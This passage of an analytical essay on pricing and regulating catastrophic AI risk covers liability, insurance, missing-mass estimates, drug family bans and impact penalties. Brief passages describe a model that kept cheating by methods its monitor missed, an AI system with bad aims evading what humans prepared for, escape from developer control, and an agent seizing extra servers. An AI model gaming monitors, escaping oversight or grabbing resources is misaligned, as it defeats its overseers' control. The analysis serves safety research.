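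Weil proposes compulsory insurance to counter developers' optimism, since an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money. This helps as long as the insurer would have to pay for most of the damage.

### Charging for harms but not crediting benefits

Strict liability can also make a company too cautious. Suppose an AI system that detects disease outbreaks earns its developer $20 million. It also saves $50 million for people who never paid for it, while its false alarms cost others $30 million. Its net benefit is $40 million. If the developer must pay for the false alarms and gets no credit for the people the system protects, it loses $10 million and withdraws the system.

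The same dispute arises over guns. A court can count the people shot with guns a dealer sold, but not the robberies that never happened because a shopkeeper might have been armed. Opponents of making the dealer pay say that charging for the harms while ignoring the benefits is worse than ignoring both. Supporters answer that the government should estimate the benefits and pay the dealer for them, and that no one should assume a benefit is as large as the harm just because it is hard to measure.

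Weil takes a similar view of AI and would support its wider benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes. He also says that liability often leads a developer to make a product safer and keep selling it. If the developer could prevent the false alarms for $5 million, it would do so and still earn $15 million. His answer is weakest where a safer version is expensive and the benefits are hard to see. For example, a government can't easily reward a developer whose AI system quietly found a weakness before anyone could use it in a cyberattack.

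As with the second-best tax, uncounted effects justify a lower charge only if there is reason to think they are good on balance. They matter even less for catastrophes, because few products could have uncounted benefits large enough to justify a serious risk of catastrophe.

### What the law allows and insurers will cover

American courts could apply strict liability to AI without new legislation, by treating the training and release of unpredictable systems as abnormally dangerous. Weil thinks they should but doesn't expect them to. Punitive damages for near misses would be a much bigger change. They normally require malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The Supreme Court also limits how far punitive damages may exceed ordinary damages, and in the clinical trial example they are 200 times as large.

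Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which injurers escape paying, whether or not anyone was reckless. Courts didn't adopt the idea, and Weil told AXRP not to expect courts to follow his advice either. A state legislature could remove the requirement of recklessness, but the constitutional limit might remain. With legislation, companies would also know about the charge in advance, whereas a court can announce a new rule only after someone has been hurt.

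Insurers may not want to cover AI. Guerreiro and colleagues mentioned in May 2026 that major insurers had recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from companies' policies. If insurers refuse to cover AI models at any price, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban for every developer that can't raise the money itself.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of nuclear plants to carry insurance but caps their liability, leaving the public to bear anything above the cap. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, suggest the Act as a possible model for AI, with liability filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil objects that a cap removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He leaves open whether the arrangement suits nuclear power, but thinks it makes no sense for AI. He argues that regulators know how to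 make nuclear plants safe, but that no rules could make AI safe short of a global ban on models above a certain capability.

One country's liability law also has limited reach. A developer could move abroad, and a court might be unable to collect damages if the developer had few assets in the country where the harm occurred. Weil suggests treaties under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts they are feasible. Governments that develop or use AI are even harder to charge. The law often shields them from lawsuits, and their officials respond more to political pressure than to the cost of damages.

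## How much catastrophic risk prices could cover

A charge restrains an optimiser only if somebody has named the harm, can measure it and trace it to whoever caused it, and can collect the money. Even then, the optimiser may respond by doing a different harm. Multiplying these four shares gives a rough estimate of how much catastrophic risk a pricing scheme could cover:

coverage = share named × share measured and attributed in time × share collected × share not displaced

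Each share is a fraction of what remains after the previous step. The shares are measured in expected harm, so one possible disaster can outweigh a thousand frequent nuisances. With invented numbers, the calculation could be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14. Out of every $100 of expected harm, the list covers $80. Courts or regulators can measure $40 of that and trace it to someone who can still be charged. They collect $20, but $6 of that harm returns in a form that isn't charged, which leaves $14.

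Nobody has measured any of the four shares for AI catastrophes, so the last two columns below vary one share at a time and keep the other three at their illustrative values.

| Share | Low | Illustration | High | Coverage at the low value | Coverage at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| Measured and attributed in time | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.8% | 22.4% |
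| Collected | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4% | 25.2% |
| Not displaced | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 6.0% | 19.0% |

Coverage ranges from under 0.1% with all four at their low values to 65% with all four at their high values. Collection can lower or raise coverage the most, because a company might be able to pay only 5% of the cost of the largest disasters, while damages for frequent near misses might recover most of the expected cost. Naming matters least, since even a perfect list would raise coverage only from 14% to 17.5%.

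The ranges are guesses, and the low value for displacement is optimistic. Estimates for polluters ranged from no detectable shift to a shift that cancelled the whole cut in pollution. The displacement share is also the only one that can fall below zero, which happens if the optimiser switches to something worse.

Coverage also differs from the amount of risk a charge removes. In the three-method example, charging the agent for a twentieth of method B's harm was enough to make it choose the harmless method. So 14% coverage could prevent far more than 14% of the harm if safer options cost little, or far less if they cost a lot.

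### Imagining disasters in advance

The share of catastrophic risk that has been named is the easiest of the four to study. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to raise it. The paper sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who look only at the record tend to assume that future events won't be much worse than the worst past one. For a new technology, whose record is short, that assumption leaves out most of the risks that matter.

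Their model for doing better is an exercise the US government already sets for insurers. It describes a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium going off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, in a light wind from the southwest. Although no such attack has happened, the insurers have to estimate what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

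Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this repeatedly for AI. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who set terms for insurance, would estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The agency would add the result to the estimates for events that have happened, publish everything, and write another story. Each round would turn one unimagined event into an imagined one, with an estimate that an insurer could use to set a premium.

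The gain from one story is simple to calculate. If a disaster has a yearly chance λ and an average loss ξ (xi), and an analyst who doesn't do the exercise would think of it anyway with probability π, that analyst underestimates the yearly cost by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A disaster with a 0.2% yearly chance and a loss of $500 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If π is 0.3, the analyst misses $700 million of that on average. The exercise is worth continuing as long as the expected value of the next story exceeds the cost of writing and underwriting it. It could remain worthwhile forever if new kinds of disaster keep becoming possible.

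Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to limit exaggeration, since people who didn't invent a story find it easier to call it nearly impossible. This depends on the underwriters staying calm. Carpenter and colleagues also consider a nervous group whose inflated estimate leads a regulator to ban something harmless. They find this more likely in the early rounds, when each story has more weight in the total.

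The paper proposes a method and models it, but nobody has yet tested it on AI. Two of the model's assumptions favour the story-writing exercise. It assumes that underwriters' errors average out to zero, though there are no real losses to check them against, and that whatever the writers imagine is recorded in enough detail to be useful. The comparison also leaves out disasters that neither analyst imagines, so it shows that writing stories raises the share named but can't show whether that share ends up at 30% or 95%. Carpenter and colleagues accept that people who have written many stories may become overconfident that little is left to imagine.

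### Estimating the unseen from what turned up once

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much is left. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The idea is to estimate the chance of seeing something new from the number of things seen exactly once. In the form that *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives,

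chance that the next observation is of an unseen type = types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose a regulator has recorded 200 accidents, and 12 types of accident occur only once in the record. If we treat each accident in turn as though it came after the other 199, 12 of the 200 would have been of a new type. The estimated chance that the next accident is of a new type is therefore 12 in 200, or 6%. Statisticians call the true chance the missing mass.

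*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for a developer deciding when to stop testing. The ordinary estimate is unreliable here because a developer who checks it every day and stops at the first good result will often stop on a lucky one. The paper's method gives an upper limit on the missing mass that holds with 95% confidence, however often the developer checks. It works like a series of bets that the missing mass is below some level. Each session without a new failure wins money, each new failure loses some, and large enough winnings are strong evidence that the missing mass is below that level.

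The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions of people using AI coding agents. A language model described what went wrong in the failed sessions, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 types of failure. At the start, when every failure was new, the missing mass was about 15%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the missing mass had fallen below 10%.

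Even if few sessions fail in a new way, those sessions can be a large share of all failures. If 15% of sessions fail and 10% of sessions fail in a new way, two-thirds of failures are of a type nobody has seen before. A price list based on the types seen by then would cover only a third of future failures.

A study of reported harms suggests coverage much closer to complete. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 publicly reported incidents using a list of 41 harms. Only one of the 41, the overburdening of ecosystems, was missing from the earlier lists they reviewed. Even if 40 of the 41 harms had appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate would be 40 ÷ 499, or 8%, and it is probably much lower.

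The results differ mainly because some types are much broader than others. Roughly 750 failed coding sessions fell into 538 types, so most types were narrow, whereas a heading such as identity theft covers thousands of different frauds. Broad types make pricing easier, because a charge for lost data applies whether an agent deleted the wrong folder or overwrote a backup. But they also make the estimate of missing mass easy to manipulate, since anyone can bring it close to zero by adding a category called "other harm".

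### Why incident records can't settle it

The method also assumes that each observation is a random draw, and public records of AI incidents aren't random. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 reports of AI agents failing or proving vulnerable, and merged duplicates to get 487 records. A campaign with many victims counts as one record. Merging makes sense for a catalogue, but it can turn a type of failure seen five times into one seen once, which raises the Good–Turing estimate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unresolved question. Kumar and colleagues also warn that their sources overlap and that duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed.

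Most reported incidents are small and sudden. Of 426 incidents involving malicious users in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. The Initiative found no more than three incidents of socioeconomic or environmental harm in any year. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues explain that such harms are scarce in the records because the databases they used define an incident as a single event, and a harm that builds up over years has no single date to record. A Good–Turing estimate from these records would mainly measure how well we know the varieties of fraud.

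The missing mass is the chance of meeting something new, and it doesn't account for how catastrophic that might be. Even if testing shows that fewer than 1% of sessions involve a new kind of failure, one session in a billion could still end in a $20 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $20,000 per session. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion sessions without a disaster. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected cost of unseen failures if an undetectably rare one can do unlimited harm.

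### What official lists name

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest inventory of AI risks. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks, extracted from 74 documents and sorted into 24 groups. The average document covered 8 of the 24, and the most thorough covered 20. Only two documents mentioned the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mentioned risks from many AI systems interacting.

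Applying Good–Turing here as well would give no evidence that the inventory is complete. If those two documents make AI welfare the rarest group, no group appears only once, and the estimated chance of meeting a new one is zero. That zero reflects how the inventory was built, because Slattery and colleagues kept revising their groups until the risks fitted, and the writers of these documents read one another.

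Two official lists deal specifically with catastrophes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with one of the same kinds of weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

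Setting these beside the groups in the inventory that could plausibly involve a catastrophe gives a mixed picture:

| Risk in the inventory | Among the EU code's four? | In California's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Yes | Yes |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | Yes, as loss of control | Yes, if it evades control or commits a serious crime |
| Propaganda, surveillance and influence at scale | Partly, as manipulation | No |
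| Concentration of power | No | No |
| Failures among many interacting AI systems | Not as such | Not as such |
| Failures of unreliable systems | No | No |

The lists all include the dangers people discuss most, and those may well make up most of the risk. The gaps are mainly in harms that are gradual or have no single culprit. California's definition excludes gradual harms by requiring a single incident, much as the incident databases do. The EU code is broader because it also tells developers to look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

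Other government documents have similar gaps. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used a language model to compare more than 950 laws, standards and similar documents with the 24 groups. Failures of governance, security weaknesses and lack of transparency came up most. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* puts concentration of power and multi-agent risks among the five groups that came up least. Most of the documents are American, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative is still validating the classifications, so the rankings are provisional. They are also based on how many documents mention a risk, so a low-ranked risk could be either neglected or small.

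The EU code and SB 53 list risks that a government might choose to price, but neither sets a charge that rises with the harm done. SB 53's fines are for breaking its rules on disclosure and reporting.

### What forecasters leave for the unforeseen

Another way to estimate the share of risk named is to ask forecasters how much risk they would assign to causes they can't name. The philosopher Toby Ord did this in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential catastrophes, those that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe within the next century at about one in six. He gave the highest estimate, one in 10, to AI whose goals conflict with ours. He put engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks from human activity at one in 30 each, other human-made risks at one in 50, and nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each.

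The entry for unforeseen risks is about 18% of the sum of all the entries, so the named risks make up about 82%, close to the 0.8 in the illustration. Ord warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If only the unforeseen entry is wrong by that much, the named risks could make up anywhere from 61% to 93% of the total.

A later forecast has no entry for unforeseen causes, but their share can be roughly estimated by subtracting the named causes from the total. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%. Experts' medians for particular causes were 3% for AI, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war, which leaves about a quarter of the total. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a total of 1%,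 with 0.38% for AI and less than 0.1% for each of the other two, which leaves more than half. These remainders are crude estimates of unforeseen risk, because medians from partly different groups don't have to add up and some of the remainder belongs to known causes such as natural disasters.

Forecasts like these probably overstate how much catastrophic risk a price list would cover. Ord's entry for AI includes every way a badly designed system might cause a catastrophe, even ways nobody has imagined. A charge on total harm would be equally broad, if anyone could collect it, but a list of charges for particular dangerous actions could miss most of those ways.

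### When the optimiser chooses the harm

The estimate so far has treated harms as if they occurred at random. If ten hazards are equally likely to strike, dealing with nine removes 90% of the risk. But an optimiser chooses its actions, so if nine out of ten profitable but dangerous actions carry a charge, it can take the tenth.

In a simple model, an optimiser can find *n* dangerous routes to its goal, each with a 5% chance of working better than the safe alternative. If any uncharged route works better, the optimiser takes it and a catastrophe follows. A charge always deters the optimiser from taking a route, and the list of charges covers 90% of the routes.

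| Routes the optimiser can find | Risk with no charges | Risk with 90% of routes charged | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99% | 0.6% |

The list covers the same share of routes in every row, but it reduces the risk less as the optimiser finds more routes. The reduction depends on the average number of uncharged routes that would work. Covering 90% of routes removes nearly 90% of the risk when that number is far below one, but hardly any when it is well above one.

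With charges in place, the probability of catastrophe could stay far below 100% even for a capable optimiser. Most companies would lose heavily from a catastrophe, so a dangerous route seldom beats a safe one. If only one route in 1,000 is dangerous and beats the safe ones, an optimiser that finds 1,000 routes causes a catastrophe 63% of the time without charges and 10% of the time with them, so charging for the listed harms removes 85% of the risk. Many disasters would also be accidents, which can reasonably be assumed to arrive at random. The objection that an optimiser will seek out unpriced dangers is strongest for a system that gains from the dangerous action itself, or for a company that gains by cutting precautions when no one charges it for doing so.

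The experiments with AI systems fall between these extremes. When Ward and colleagues penalised a model's most common way of cheating at a number game, the model still cheated about half as much as before, always by methods the monitor missed.

An optimiser's choices also undermine the methods for filling in the list. Good–Turing estimates assume that future cases resemble past ones. Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for a change in the tasks an AI system faces only if they know what the change is. An optimiser that moves to whatever actions the list omits changes how likely those actions are, in a way nobody knows in advance. Testing would show the missing mass shrinking until the list came into force, after which it could grow again.

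Carpenter and colleagues see the same problem in their own proposal. An AI system with bad aims might study what humans have imagined and prepared for, and do something else. They suggest keeping some of the stories secret, which could help the people who monitor such a system but doesn't help with pricing, because a company can't respond to a charge it doesn't know about.

### Steps that many disasters share

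A good reply to the objection is that thousands of routes to catastrophe may all require the same few steps. Carpenter and colleagues describe a terrorist who asks an AI model for a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory at a school or company, makes five vials and spreads the poison through New York subway cars. A different terrorist could choose another poison, city or way of spreading it, but would still need a laboratory and materials. Someone who controls access to these doesn't have to guess the rest of the plan. Likewise, an AI system trying to escape its developer's control would need computers to run on, whatever it did afterwards.

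Records of real failures give this some support. Kumar and colleagues fitted the 487 records in their registry into twelve attack surfaces, the parts of a system through which trouble can enter, and eight families of starting points. But tests can still miss much of a short list. One well-known collection of 1,054 security tests for AI agents covers three of the twelve surfaces, and every test involves an attacker. The registry includes 92 failures that happened without one.

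The reply works only if the shared steps are necessary, not just common. Suppose the optimiser in the model finds 1,000 routes and 99% of them require a step that carries a charge. Ten routes avoid it, and the risk of catastrophe is still 40%. If only one route avoids it, the risk falls to 5%. So the case for charging at shared steps depends on whether there is any practical way around them for each kind of disaster. The answer is reassuring for making a nuclear weapon, which takes enriched uranium or plutonium, but much less so for a cyberattack, which may need only a laptop and a rented AI model.

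Even at a necessary step, a price can work poorly because most people who take the step mean no harm. Suppose one order of laboratory supplies in a billion leads to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. A charge equal to the expected harm would be $1,000 an order, which would be a serious burden for a school but wouldn't deter a terrorist. A charge works better where dangerous uses need far more of the priced item than harmless ones do, as might be true of the computing power for training the most capable models.

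## Rules that reach harms nobody listed

A charge on laboratory supplies can raise the cost of a plot that nobody foresaw, but only if somebody knew which supplies such a plot would need. Other rules require less foresight. A government can ban a whole family of actions, or forbid everything it hasn't approved. The designer of an AI system can penalise any large change to the world, or limit how hard the system searches for the best option. All of these rules also hinder harmless actions, and much of the argument about them is over how often they do so.

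### Banning families instead of members

Drug law is a good place to study broad bans because some chemists design drugs to stay off the list of banned substances. When a government bans a drug by name, a manufacturer can alter the molecule slightly and sell something with much the same effect. Officials call these products new psychoactive substances. Yudkowsky's imagined system did something similar when it moved from heroin to cocaine.

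The European Union's drugs agency, known as the EMCDDA until 2024 and now as the EUDA, counts the psychoactive substances that appear in Europe for the first time each year. EMCDDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2024) reports about 50 a year from 2016 to 2022, and 26 in 2023. The number then rose again, to 47 in 2024 according to EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2025), and to 50 in 2025 according to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026).

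Many governments now ban whole families of related drugs. In February 2018, the United States temporarily banned every unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl, a very strong painkiller, by one or more of five kinds of chemical change. The order was meant to stop traffickers from inventing new versions faster than officials could ban them, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) by GAO, Congress's auditors. Congress later made the ban permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* describes.

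Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 covers any substance that alters a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, apart from exemptions such as alcohol, nicotine and caffeine. Defining substances by their effect resembles a charge on outcomes, since the law also covers new molecules with the same effect. But a prosecutor has to show what a new molecule does to people, and even experts may not know.

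### Where the chemists went next

Between 2012 and 2019, 38 relatives of fentanyl reached Europe and caused an estimated 285 deaths in known outbreaks. American, European and Chinese controls, including China's ban on the whole family in 2019, quickly drove them off the market. Manufacturers replaced them with nitazenes, a chemically different family of opioids, and have more recently begun selling a third family, the orphines. EUDA's yearly counts show the move:

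| Year | All new substances | New opioids | Fentanyls | Nitazenes | Orphines | Other opioids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 47 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 50 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The nitazenes that replaced fentanyl's relatives were at least as dangerous. In 2023, they played a part in 163 deaths in Estonia and Latvia alone. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 285 deaths from fentanyl's relatives, because that count includes only known outbreaks. A fall in Afghan opium production may also have encouraged the switch to synthetic opioids. Still, a regulator who counted only fentanyls would have thought the problem had disappeared.

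Britain banned the nitazene family in January 2025 and China did so on 1 July, according to UNODC's *China* (2025). EUDA reports early signs that the Chinese ban is reducing supplies to Europe, and suggests that orphines may replace nitazenes. By January 2026, five EU countries had reported 18 deaths of people exposed to orphines. But orphine detections had begun to rise in mid-2024, a year before China's ban. Manufacturers may have been responding to earlier bans on individual nitazenes, or trying out another product.

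British death records offer better evidence that a family ban can work. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (2026) counted the drugs that toxicologists found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2007 and 2022. Synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis and are often very potent, were found 112 times in 2021. China banned many families of them that year, and the count fell to 14 in 2022. Britain had banned the same drugs earlier with little visible effect, which suggests that a ban is most effective where the drugs are manufactured.

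The study compares dates, so it can't rule out other causes. For example, some stimulants were already disappearing before China banned them. Its data also end too early to show whether the market recovered. European seizures of synthetic cannabinoid powder fell from 503 kilograms in 2022 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 159 in 2024, and EUDA sees signs that production has moved to Europe.

A family ban can also fail to cover the ingredients used to make the drugs. TalkingDrugs' *Playing Whack-a-Mole*, an article critical of such bans, reports that seizures of fentanyl coming directly from China to the United States fell from about 127 kilograms in 2018 to 5.5 kilograms in 2019. Chinese manufacturers then sold more of the ingredients, many of which have legal uses, and producers in Mexico turned them into fentanyl.

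Banning a whole family of drugs forces the optimiser to find a less similar substitute. Chemists who could once escape a ban by changing a few atoms now need a new kind of molecule, a new country or a new product. This takes time and sometimes fails. After the cannabinoid ban, manufacturers introduced replacements called OXIZIDs, which never became popular. But Marthe Vandeputte, who studies nitazenes, told TalkingDrugs in *Will China's Nitazenes Ban Work?* that there are "endless options to choose from". Substitutes that differ more from the banned drugs also tend to be the ones doctors know least about.

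### What broad bans cost

The harshest assessment is *Legal Approaches to New Psychoactive Substances* (van Amsterdam, Burgess and van den Brink, 2023), which reviews the British law and a German one that bans seven chemical families. It concludes that the harm to public health outweighs the legal advantages. In England and Wales, the share of adults using new substances fell from 0.9% to 0.4%, but deaths involving them rose from 123 in 2016 to 258 in 2021. In Germany, street dealers' share of sales rose from 15% in 2016 to 72% in 2019.

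The evidence van Amsterdam and colleagues present is more mixed than their conclusion. In Germany, the share of drug deaths involving new substances fell from 5.7% to 1.4%. In Scotland, where deaths rose most, about two-thirds involved illegal benzodiazepines, a kind of sedative, usually with ordinary opioids. Doctors had begun prescribing fewer benzodiazepines before the law changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge such problems, and neither evaluation could show whether the law had reduced the total harm from drugs.

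Users can also switch to an older drug. After the 2016 act, new stimulants were detected less often in British deaths, while cocaine was detected far more. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* suggests that some users went back to cocaine, which may be deadlier than what they gave up. But detections of new stimulants fell by only about 70 a year, while stimulant deaths rose by several hundred, so switching could explain much of the rise only if many people had been using the new drugs without dying. A broad ban on new harms can therefore push people towards a listed harm if the penalties for the listed one don't deter them.

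Banning a whole family of drugs can also ban harmless ones. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is structurally similar to some controlled drugs, and researchers told GAO that strict controls make it harder to find medicines like it. The US government approved all 28 applications to study the banned fentanyl-related drugs, typically within two months of receiving a complete application. But some researchers, especially students, avoid controlled drugs altogether, so the approval count doesn't include them. Defence lawyers and civil rights groups worried that people could receive long sentences for possessing substances that might turn out to be harmless.

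GAO found that police encountered fewer unlisted fentanyl analogues after the American order, but didn't determine why. China's ban followed fifteen months later, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the American order.

### A catch-all clause in tax law

Tax authorities often define a forbidden class of arrangements by its purpose. A general anti-avoidance rule lets them disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax and charge the company what it would otherwise have owed, even if nobody described the arrangement in advance. The rule therefore extends an existing price, whereas a drug ban replaces a price with a prohibition.

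China introduced a general anti-avoidance rule in January 2008. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found less tax avoidance after the rule was introduced. The law that introduced it also cut the main rate of company tax from 33% to 25%, which made avoidance less rewarding, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the rule's effect.

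Evidence from several countries is more convincing. In *The general anti-avoidance rule*, Cowx and Kerr (2024) compared firms in countries that adopted or strengthened such a rule with firms elsewhere. Tax avoidance fell significantly, and fell most among the firms that had previously avoided the most tax. The effect was strongest where the company has to prove that its arrangement is legitimate. That is encouraging for unlisted harms, because a company usually knows more than a regulator about why it chose an unusual method.

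The drawback is that a company may not know whether an arrangement is acceptable until an official or court decides, and it may give up a useful one to be safe. Koch, Rehrl and Spengel assessed the EU's much wider set of anti-avoidance measures in *More Is Not Always Better*. They found that the measures had closed particular channels for avoidance, but that the extra revenue looked small compared with the cost of complying and the damage to investment and innovation.

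When a tax authority wins a case, it can collect the missing money with interest, which leaves the public roughly where it would have been. Most catastrophes can't be reversed this way, so a catch-all clause that a court applies after a disaster has the same limits as liability.

### Asking for permission first

An approval rule forbids an action until someone has shown that it is safe enough. An action that nobody thought of therefore has, in effect, an infinite price instead of a price of zero, and the price comes down only after someone examines the action.

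The best-known success of this kind of rule involved thalidomide, a sedative. An estimated 10,000 children around the world were born with severe defects after their mothers took it. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug. She first objected that the safety data were inadequate, and then asked about reports of nerve damage. Doctors didn't connect the drug with birth defects until late 1961, more than a year after the company applied for approval. The rule prevented a harm nobody had listed because it required the company to show that the drug was safe, which the company couldn't do.

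In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that a new drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, with little sign that the average new drug was better. Patients who might have benefited from the missing drugs are much harder to identify than the children thalidomide injured, so an examiner has more to fear from approving a bad drug than from rejecting a good one.

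The value of requiring approval depends on how often the examiner makes each kind of mistake. Suppose companies propose 1,000 actions, of which 999 would each bring $10 million in benefits and one would cause a $20 billion disaster. With no rule, the public loses about $10 billion overall. With an examiner who stops the disaster 80% of the time and rejects a tenth of the good actions, the public gains about $5 billion on average. But if the disaster would cost $200 billion, the same examiner leaves an average loss of about $31 billion, and forbidding everything would be better.

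An approval system can also turn into a ban. *Synthetic Cathinone and Cannabinoid Designer Drugs Pose a Major Risk* lists New Zealand among the countries that chose to approve low-risk recreational drugs before sale, and notes that nobody had yet assessed how well such systems worked. In 2014, New Zealand's parliament cancelled the temporary approvals and stopped companies from using animal tests to prove their products safe, which left them no practical way to meet the standard.

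In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed rules for the most advanced AI that fall between liability and full approval. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

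The waiting period needs the least foresight of these measures, because testers don't have to know what to look for if a fault is likely to appear within three months. A fault that takes longer to appear, or that a model hides, would still get through. A power to block training is weaker than a permission requirement unless the law makes companies wait for an answer, because otherwise training continues whenever officials miss the danger.

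Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable, since established companies can pay for evaluators more easily than new rivals can, and Amodei runs one of the established companies. But it is mainly a reason to be careful about who writes the tests and who has to take them, not evidence about whether testing would prevent a catastrophe.

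Approval also works only if the action can wait. Training a large model takes months, so it can wait. An AI agent that takes thousands of steps an hour can't wait for approval at each one, so people can approve what it has access to but not everything it does with that access.

### Charging for any large change

A designer who can't list the harms could instead penalise change itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must not change any attribute missing from its objective. Suppose the website in their example starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 5. If the robot can't alter the last two, it raises revenue and engagement to 5, which uses up the site's resources and brings the total value to its maximum of 20. But this requires the robot to know that well-being is one of the things it must hold constant.

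Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, avoid this by measuring which situations the system can still bring about. The penalty is

average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*))

*R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the system can get from *x* to *s*. It equals one if the system is already in *s*, decreases the longer it takes to get there, and is zero if *s* can't be reached. The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would exist if the system had done nothing.

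Suppose a robot can be on the left or right of a room, and a vase in the room can be whole or broken, which gives four states. For simplicity, each state the robot can reach counts as 1, however long the journey. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four states. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only two, so the penalty for breaking it is 2/4, or 0.5. If crossing the room through the vase earns 1.0 and walking round it earns 0.9, the penalty reduces the score for the first route to 0.5. The robot therefore walks round the vase, even though nobody listed breaking it as a harm.

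The choice of baseline can change how a robot behaves. Krakovna and colleagues describe a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot has a reason to stop the person from eating the sushi, because eating it can't be undone. In another example, a robot is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the robot can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken in that world. Their solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

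Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise changes in how well the system could pursue other goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, an action *a* scores

reward(*a*) − λ × average over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

Each *Q*ᵢ is the score the system could expect on an extra, possibly arbitrary goal *i* after taking the action or doing nothing. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses.

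Suppose an agent has to speed up a database, λ is 1, and doing nothing would leave it able to score 10 on each of three extra goals. Rewriting the code earns 5 and changes those scores to 10, 11 and 10. The average change is 0.3, so the rewrite scores 4.7. Taking over the company's other servers earns 8 but changes the scores to 30, 10 and 25. The average change is 11.7, so the takeover scores −3.7. The designer didn't have to list the takeover, because control of more servers helps with many different goals.

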